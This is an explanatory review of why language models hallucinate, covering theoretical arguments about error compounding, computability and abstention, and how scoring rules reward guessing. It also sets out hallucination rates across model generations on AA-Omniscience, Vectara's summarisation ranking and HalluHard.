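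Better models should therefore make fewer errors wherever there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, grammar and arithmetic. They should improve much less on birthdays that are missing from the training text. Errors in the training text are a separate cause of false answers, and can push the error rate above the minimum.

### Whether errors compound in long answers

Kalai and Vempala argued that writing one token at a time does not in itself cause hallucination. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token, so even a perfect model of documents could write one token at a time. They allowed that real models might still have problems because their computing power is limited. For example, a model might start a sentence that has no true ending.

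Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the method itself was the problem. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises the argument he made in 2023. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, so a model that is right on 99% of its tokens would write a correct 500-token answer only about 0.7% of the time.

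The calculation is correct, but the result depends heavily on e. If e falls to 0.0001, the same formula gives a 95% chance of an error-free answer. Even under LeCun's assumptions, models can become reliable over longer answers if the error rate per token falls fast enough.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 500 tokens each and gets 1% of the tokens wrong, which makes 500 errors. If the errors are independent, on average fewer than one answer will be free of them. But if all 500 fall in five answers about subjects on which the model is weak, the other 95 have no errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes LeCun's estimate as loose for this reason, and cites evidence that error rates can fall at certain points in a text. It also notes that taking the most common result of several attempts can improve a model's reasoning, which would not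 happen if errors built up in the same way in every attempt.

Dependence between mistakes can also increase error, because a model reads its earlier mistakes as part of the text it is continuing, and they may lead it into more. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) sets lower and upper limits on how total error grows with length. An answer ten times as long contains ten times as much error if mistakes do not affect later tokens, and a hundred times as much in the worst case. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula in which the chance of failure at each step rises with the chances of failure at all the earlier steps. If the steps are otherwise equally hard, the chance of failure grows by a constant percentage per step. At 1% per step, it is about 2.7 times as high at step 100 as at step 1. The formula illustrates how errors could compound, but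 the paper did not fit it to data.

Experiments with arithmetic suggest that a model may continue a mistake even when its internal activity contains signs that something is wrong. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reported that models often got the last digit of a result wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better on that digit when researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper described simple compounding of errors as an unsatisfying explanation and proposed that a model may detect the error in its own text, then continue as if the task required wrong text. If so, training might teach models to go back and correct the error.

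LeCun's argument depends more on whether a model can recover from an early mistake than on the exact value of e. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats compounding formally, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable for a biography, where a false date stays on the page whatever follows, but much less so for a calculation in which the model checks its work and only the final result counts. LeCun's formula therefore gives no general reason to expect reliability to stop improving, though it explains why long factual answers are harder to get entirely right than short ones.

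### A theorem about every computable model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, made a much broader claim. They treated a language model as a computer program that gives an output for every input, and assumed that each input has exactly one correct output. They counted a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input. This definition covers any mistake, plausible or not.

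Their proof uses Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. They list models and questions, then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from the first model's, the answer to question 2 differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. The list includes each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, so further training does not help.

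A small change makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to question n can be defined to differ from the answers of all the first n models. The third model, for example, is then wrong on question 3 and on every later question.

This shows that for any such list of models, there is some set of correct answers that every model gets at least partly wrong. It does not show that the questions people actually ask have such answers. Xu and colleagues also concluded that hallucination is unavoidable in practice, because their formal world is part of the real one. But they constructed the correct answers to contradict the models, whereas the capital of France does not depend on what a model says.

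Xu and colleagues also gave examples of real problems that are too hard for models with limited computing time. One is to list every string of n characters that can be made from two letters. There are 2ⁿ such strings, which is more than a billion when n is 30. Adding layers lets a model do more computation, but as n grows, the number of strings soon outgrows any fixed increase. Making a model larger should therefore not, by itself, remove errors on the largest versions of these problems. Xu and colleagues accept that their general theorem no longer applies when a model receives extra information from a database or another tool.

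Other researchers have since strengthened the theorem and disputed its importance. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) constructs a single set of acceptable answers on which every language model fails infinitely often, whatever its design or training data. The paper also holds that such failures can be made very rare. Both claims can be true because a model that failed only on questions longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many questions, but almost nobody would ask one.

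*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a different approach, studying what happens when components of a model disagree. It finds that the model must then give something up and that its answer may be overconfident, but states that this does not prove the answer false.

### What declining to answer changes

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot hallucinate if it never answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful exception, a program with a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers. It answers questions it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, so hallucination is not inevitable for every useful system.

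Such a program can answer only a narrow range of questions. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) applies established results about computability to the trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing an answer to many questions. There are collections of yes-or-no questions for which no program can always finish and answer every question correctly. A program that always finishes and never answers falsely must therefore decline to answer some of these questions. The paper does not claim a new theorem or estimate how many everyday questions are of this type.

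Related work on text generation has found a similar trade-off. Kalai and colleagues summarise it as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

A model also needs some way to identify which questions to decline, and this may not require a very large model. In Kalai and colleagues' example from a post on OpenAI's website, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to assess whether that is enough to answer. A larger model may therefore have more knowledge without getting better at identifying the limits of that knowledge.

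### Why a model may guess instead

Kalai and colleagues argue that even if declining to answer avoids errors, the usual way of scoring tests gives developers a reason not to train models to do it. A test that counts only right answers favors guessing over declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing an unknown birthday.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations.

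The 2025 paper proposes removing the reward for weak guesses by deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the test requires. A right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, so a model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points from guessing. This equals (p − t) ÷ (1 − t), so guessing beats declining only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, which the paper misprints as 2.

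| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school and university entrance examinations already use penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues want stated penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, not only in special tests for hallucination. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, no single policy on when to answer suits every test, unless the model is always right.

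In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. They applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. On the ordinary test, the method reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

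The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The method now scored better than a single answer for every model and penalty. At a penalty of 0, however, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining, so that result needs some caution. At the other penalties, the experiment supports their claim that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile.

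"Why Language Models Hallucinate" does not show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from scoring, because it includes no experiments that train models under different scoring rules. Developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but they can still reward abstention, whatever the public tests measure. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and answered 26% wrongly, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and answered 75% wrongly. OpenAI released the newer model even though it was slightly less accurate, at 22% against 24%.

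If Kalai and colleagues are right, greater knowledge alone will not stop larger models from guessing. Search will not remove the incentive either, since a model that finds no clear answer can still gain points by guessing on an ordinary test. Stating the penalty for wrong answers helped only partly in their experiment. The models declined more questions as the required confidence rose, but without the checking method, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is less than they would have scored by declining every question.

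## Questions answered from memory: the record across model generations

SimpleQA counts abstentions separately, which allows a direct comparison of old and new models. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers on it as the older o4-mini, because it declined half the questions. Scores on SimpleQA are not directly comparable with scores on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the test.

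In an earlier comparison of model generations, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported a change in the opposite direction, with newer models less likely than older ones to decline a question. A model that stops declining questions before it has learned the answers will give more wrong answers, so it may not be more reliable even though it knows more.

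AA-Omniscience provides the fullest record of what happened next. Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025 and has since run it on new models and many older ones. By March 2026, its results covered more than 200 models and settings, including some models from 2024.

### What the test asks and how it is marked

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources and to revise or discard unclear ones. For example, several cases fit a question about remoteness of damage in contract law, so the revised version specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.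 The scores therefore measure performance on difficult specialist questions, and models probably make fewer errors on the questions people usually ask.

The models have no access to search or documents. People who use a model with a search engine still depend partly on what it has memorised, because the model uses that to choose its search terms. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has not memorised the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

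Before each question, the model is told to give only the answer, and to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Many users give no such instruction, so models may guess more in ordinary use than on this test.

Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for this because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. The grading rules are strict in some cases and lenient in others. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" counts as incorrect, so some wrong answers are imprecise rather than invented. But if a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, and that it could have been either of two philosophers, its answer counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is wrong.

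### The first results

In November 2025 only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with 36% of the questions answered correctly and about 31% wrongly. Grok 4 answered 39% correctly and gave wrong answers to 64% of the rest, or about 39% of all the questions, so its score was just above zero.

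The instruction to abstain had a limited effect on most models. One model declined 58% of the questions, but no other model declined more than 35%. GPT-5 matched Grok 4's accuracy of 39%, but its conditional hallucination rate was 81%.

Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower conditional hallucination rates. General ability was also a poor predictor of performance on this test. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did badly on it despite doing well on a collection of other tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, had a higher net score than larger and more recent versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. These results fit the expectation that increasing a model's size adds knowledge but does not necessarily improve its judgment about when to decline.

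The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A model's overall score may therefore be a poor guide for someone who needs the model for only one of these fields.

### One year of leaders

The table gives the best result on each measure at five dates. The last three columns often list different models, because the model that answers the most questions correctly is rarely the one that guesses least.

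| Date | Questions | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest conditional hallucination rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,000 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | Jackson and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 6,000 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 25% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | Jackson and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 6,000 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) | Jackson and colleagues |
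| September 2026 | 6,000 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) | Jackson and colleagues |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | 3,000 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | Artificial Analysis |

The March entry for the lowest conditional rate leaves out the older Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus, which the leaderboard listed at 0%. Those zeros are probably missing values, because neither model appears in the detailed March data and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch.

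On the original 6,000 questions, the highest net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in ten months, and the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67%. Facts that became public after the older models were trained can explain little of this improvement, because fewer than 2% of the questions concern information that first became available in 2025.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and most models scored lower as a result. A lower score in November than in September therefore does not mean that a model got worse. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most accurate model on the test, rose from 43 to 46, which the removal of easy questions does not explain.

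The change of questions lowered most scores, so the new record of 54 is harder to attribute to that change. It is probably a real improvement on September's 44, but the 10-point difference is not a reliable measure of how large the improvement is.

Developers could also raise their models' scores by training on the questions. Artificial Analysis limits this risk by publishing only a sample, originally 600 questions, and keeping the rest private. When it introduced version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. Scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower, so there was no sign that models in general had gained from training on them.

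### Knowing more and admitting more

A model can reduce its wrong answers by learning more facts or by declining more of the questions it cannot answer. The wrong-answer rate combines the two:

Wrong-answer rate = (100% − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

The number of wrong answers also equals accuracy minus net score, when all three are on a scale of 100. Readers can therefore calculate it even when the leaderboard gives only those two figures.

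From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the conditional rate rose but the number of wrong answers fell. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%, so it gave about 0.81 × 61 = 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 in April 2026, so it gave about 57 − 20 = 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, and its conditional rate was 37 ÷ 43, or about 86%. One could therefore report either that OpenAI's newer model hallucinated more or that it gave a quarter fewer wrong answers.

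All of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5 came from knowing the answers to many questions that GPT-5 had missed. When it did not know an answer, it was slightly more likely to guess. If it had guessed only as often as GPT-5 in those cases, it would have given about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 37.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article on the model's release, emphasised the conditional rate and compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 (36%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (50%). GPT-5.5 also compared badly on the wrong-answer rate. Claude Opus 4.7's conditional rate and net score of 26 give about 46 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions, so GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

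Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 26 to 20 on the net score, which deducts a full point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version might deduct only half a point, in which case GPT-5.5 would lead by about 38 to 36.

Google's models show the difference between knowledge and guessing more clearly. The next table uses the March 2026 data from Jackson and colleagues for every model except GPT-5.5. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and conditional rate, or for GPT-5.5 from the accuracy and net score. GPT-5's accuracy in these data is about two points higher than at launch.

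| Model | Right, per 100 | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 | Declined or partly right, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 87% | 53 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 56 | 91% | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 50% | 22 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17 | 78% | 65 | 18 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (reasoning) | 17 | 26% | 22 | 61 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20 | 38% | 30 | 50 |
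| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41 | 82% | 49 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 38 | 51% | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 44 | 80% | 45 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 57 | 86% | 37 | 6 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was no more likely to decline when it lacked the answer. Wrong answers fell from 53 to 40 per 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many correctly as Gemini 3 Pro but declined far more often, and wrong answers fell by a larger amount, from 40 to 22 per 100.

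Anthropic's small Haiku models changed in the same way as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku both answered about 17% of the questions correctly, but the newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers. A small model can therefore become much more reliable without knowing more. However, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most of the questions, so it was of little use for questions this hard.

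The finding by Zhou and colleagues fits the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, in which declined or partly right answers fell from 50 per 100 to 6. But some later models from Google and Anthropic decline much more often than their predecessors, so making models more capable does not inevitably make them decline less.

By November 2026 the leading models had greater knowledge than earlier ones but differed widely in how often they guessed. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, less than half as many as GPT-5. But its conditional rate was still about 69%, because it gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it did not get right.

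Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a conditional rate of 11%. If c is its number of right answers per 100, then its wrong answers are 0.11 × (100 − c), and:

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. That is about 9 fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1, and about 17 fewer wrong ones. If the scoring deducted half a point for each wrong answer instead of a full point, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 56 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 57.

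Gemini 4 Carbon's result is the strongest evidence so far that a model can answer most questions in a difficult set and rarely give false answers to the rest. Its accuracy was only about 4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its conditional rate was 11% instead of 50%. The comparison is approximate because the questions changed, but most of the reduction in errors seems to have come from declining to answer more often.

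### Why the scores do not form a single trend

Wrong answers per 100 questions fell from 49 for GPT-5 to 37 for GPT-5.5, but comparing other pairs of models can show either a large improvement or a decline. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave only 30 wrong answers per 100, fewer than GPT-5.5, because it declined about half the questions. OpenAI's later models answered far more questions correctly, but when they lacked the right answer, they often guessed instead of declining. After GPT-5, the number of wrong answers dropped to 32 for GPT-5.1, rose to 45 for GPT-5.2 and was 37 for GPT-5.5.

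Results also differ between versions of GPT-4o. The August 2024 version gave about 45 wrong answers per 100, 1.5 times as many as the November version, but its accuracy was only 4 points higher. Both versions have the same name, so a comparison between "GPT-4o" and a later model is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

A reasoning model's error rate can also depend on its effort setting, which lets users choose how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. In the March data, GPT-5.1 gave 32 wrong answers per 100 at high effort and 64 with reasoning switched off, a larger difference than between most successive models.

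Higher effort does not always reduce wrong answers. GPT-5.2 gave 38 at medium effort and 45 at extra-high effort, though at the higher setting it attempted many more questions and also got more right. The reported fall between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 compares GPT-5 at high effort with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, but the difference in settings matters little because GPT-5.5 gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 at high effort.

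Some of the later scores may combine answers from more than one model. The September 2026 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues lists Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a "fallback", which suggests the older model answered some questions in place of Fable 5. The entries for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 also list a fallback.

Artificial Analysis has also changed the grader. It replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026, after Google withdrew the older model, and then moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. A stricter or more lenient grader can change a score even if the answers stay the same, which may explain why GPT-5's accuracy rose about two points between November and March. Chance is a less likely explanation, because net scores barely changed when Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. A shift of this size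 is small compared with the differences between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but large enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

The questions are also limited because they are all in English and many come from American and British sources. Jackson and colleagues also warn that GPT-5 may have worded them in a way that suits OpenAI's models.

The conditional hallucination rate is the least suitable measure for following progress, because a model can lower it by declining more questions. In September 2026 the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It declined or partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right, but the rate does not measure how many it could answer. The smallest model in the March data, Gemma 3 270M, answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly, yet its conditional rate of 32% was lower than that of almost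 every large model. It gave about 37 wrong answers for each right one, and its net score was about −31.

Even a leading company's model can achieve a low conditional rate by leaving many questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest conditional rate in November 2026, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. It made so few errors that a net score below 46 means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher conditional rate but was more useful as measured by net score.

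Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. Kalai and colleagues had complained that the main tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance, but since January 2026 AA-Omniscience has counted towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of general ability. In the current index, accuracy has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the conditional rate has a weight of 5%. A fall in the conditional rate from 91% to 50%, as between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore raises a model's score about as much as a 20-point rise in accuracy.

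The formula may reward abstention too much. A model that declined every question would score 5 of the 15 points. Based on its March figures, Gemini 3 Pro would score only about 6, although it answered more than half of the questions correctly.

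## Long answers, summaries and citations: independent tests

AA-Omniscience tests short answers that a grader can compare with a reference answer. People also ask models for summaries, biographies and advice with sources. One such reply may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so tests of longer answers need a different way of counting errors.

### Rates per claim and rates per answer

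Researchers usually grade a long answer by splitting it into claims and checking each one. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, and only the year is wrong (it should be 1867). The error rate per claim is therefore one in three, but a test that reports errors per answer would count the whole reply as wrong.

The difference between the error rate per claim and the error rate per answer grows with length. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of answers with ten claims will contain at least one error, as will about 33% of answers with forty claims. A model that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher error rate per answer, even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

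A rate per claim has a different weakness, because a model can lower it by making fewer and vaguer claims. *HalluHard* (2026), a paper on testing long answers with citations, points out that such tests therefore usually also report recall, which is how much of the relevant information an answer includes.

### Summaries of a given article

A summary is easier to check than a biography because the grader needs only the article. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on summarisation since 2023. It asks each model to summarise a set of articles using only the information they contain. A grading model called HHEM, which Vectara also sells, compares each summary with its article and scores the summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

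Vectara's hallucination rate is calculated per answer. The instructions forbid outside knowledge, so a summary can fail for adding a true statement that is not in the article. If a model refuses to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles answered separately. Without that second figure, a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles, and readers would not notice.

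The first set had 1,000 articles. Leading models improved on it over two years, until so many had low rates of faulty summaries that the ranking no longer separated them well. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that by late 2025 the lowest rate was about 0.6%, for a model from the Chinese company Ant Group. That is about six faulty summaries in 1,000, so a few summaries could change the order of the best models.

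In late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and the company rates about half of them as high complexity. One example is a page from a technical manual that explains how a device's pin settings determine the way it starts up.

Rates on the new set were much higher. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%, while the company's new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 were all above 10%. The articles were harder and Vectara had also changed the instructions slightly, so the higher rates don't mean that models had become worse.

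Rates from the two sets therefore should not be plotted on one trend line. Models can be compared within the new set, including some older ones, because Vectara reran many models from the first ranking. A rise in a model's rate from the first set to the new one indicates how much harder the new test is for that model.

Later results on the new set show no dramatic fall in hallucination rates. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, which reproduces figures from May 2026, gives 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better than GPT-5, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both, at 5.5%.

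Models rank very differently on summaries than on questions answered from memory. In the March 2026 data for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than any other model, but its hallucination rate on summaries was four times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A summary requires no memorised facts, and a model that has memorised more may also have more to add. Kalai and Vempala's theory gives no reason to expect base models to contradict a document, yet finished assistants often departed from the new articles, sometimes by adding to them rather than contradicting them.

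Hallucination rates also tended to be higher for longer articles. Models may summarize long texts less accurately, but summaries of longer articles can also contain more claims, because Vectara allows a summary to be up to 20% of the article's length. The rate per summary would then rise even if the rate per claim stayed the same.

### Claims that need a source

*HalluHard* tests a harder task, in which the model has to find its own sources. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. According to The Decoder, a separate model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source in the text for its factual claims. The Decoder's article contrasted the results with Jensen Huang's claim that AI no longer hallucinated.

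To limit the cost of grading, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and drew five claims at random from every answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field. Their grading software searches the web for each cited source and opens the full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

Programming answers needed a different method, in which the grader read the whole answer, because a function that looks invented on its own may be one that the model defined a few lines earlier. The researchers gave each of 600 answers to GPT-5-mini, which had web search, and told it to look for invented installation steps, imports and function calls. An answer failed if it contained at least one.

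The overall averages in the next table therefore combine three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate. They are useful for comparing models on this test, but they are not the percentage of all claims that were false.

| Model | Average | Programming | Medical guidelines | Research | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
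| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |

Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest of any model in the test. But Opus 4.5 made slightly more errors in programming with search than without it, and GPT-5.2 Thinking made slightly more in legal cases.

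The average hallucination rate fell by 13 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 without search or extra reasoning. Larger models also hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-5-nano averaged 85.1%, GPT-5-mini 75.9% and GPT-5 71.8%, and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models followed the same order. *HalluHard* says the GPT-5 models improved consistently with size in all fields, but on medical guidelines GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 both had rates of about 93%.

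The conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which excludes questions a model answers correctly, did not fall as consistently with model size. The hallucination rate per claim counts true claims in its denominator, so a model that knows more can lower it without becoming more willing to admit ignorance.

Drawing five claims from each answer gives long and short answers about the same weight, but it does not fully remove the advantage of caution. A model that made only a few safe claims would still have a low error rate, even if its answers were not very useful.

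### A real source may not support the claim

A citation to a real paper that does not contain the claimed result is harder to catch than an invented reference, because a reader has to open the paper and find the relevant passage, not just check that it exists. *HalluHard* gives separate figures for the two failures on research questions. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other two.

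| Model | Reference failed | Content not supported | Unsupported claim with a valid reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |

The calculation assumes that a claim with an invented reference also counts as unsupported. This assumption seems safe because each model's overall error rate in this field is at most 1.5 points above its rate of unsupported content.

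Search removed about four-fifths of the failed references for both models. Unsupported content fell by 65% for Claude Opus 4.5 but by only 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Most of the improvement in GPT-5.2 Thinking came from replacing invented references with real ones. With search, about 45% of its claims still cited a real source that did not support them, almost the same share as without search.

One likely cause is that the models could not open linked PDFs, the main format for many research papers, while the grader could. A model may have seen a title and a short extract, then written about details it had not read. Some of these errors might disappear with a better reading tool, without any change in the model. The researchers also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages while GPT more often found research papers, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

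Even without search, models got references wrong less often than content. The researchers suggest this is because paper titles appear in many places online, while the details usually appear only in the full text. This fits Kalai and Vempala's argument about rare facts.

### Errors that carry over, and questions models decline

In the fields that require citations, error rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. *HalluHard* attributes the rise to models building on their own mistakes.

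The repeated references show that some errors carry over, but not how much of the rise this explains. Follow-up questions may also ask for details that are harder to get right. The programming conversations lend this some support, since their error rate fell in later turns. They typically began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to invent details. Replacing the first answer with a corrected one before asking the same follow-up would separate the two causes.

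The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Some questions were about artworks and papers that did not exist. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. The researchers think this is because the training text usually contains some trace of an obscure paper, enough for a model to guess but not to guess reliably, and no trace of an invented one. The Māori example from Kalai and colleagues illustrates the same problem.

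A test of abstention that asks only about invented people or papers will make models look better at admitting ignorance than they are when asked about obscure real ones.

### Old failures on new models

Invented references were among the best-known failures of early chatbots. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They looked up the cited works and found that 55% of the citations were fake.

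Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely invented citations, although some others still invented them. The experiment was part of their larger study at Stanford University, in which they retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026.

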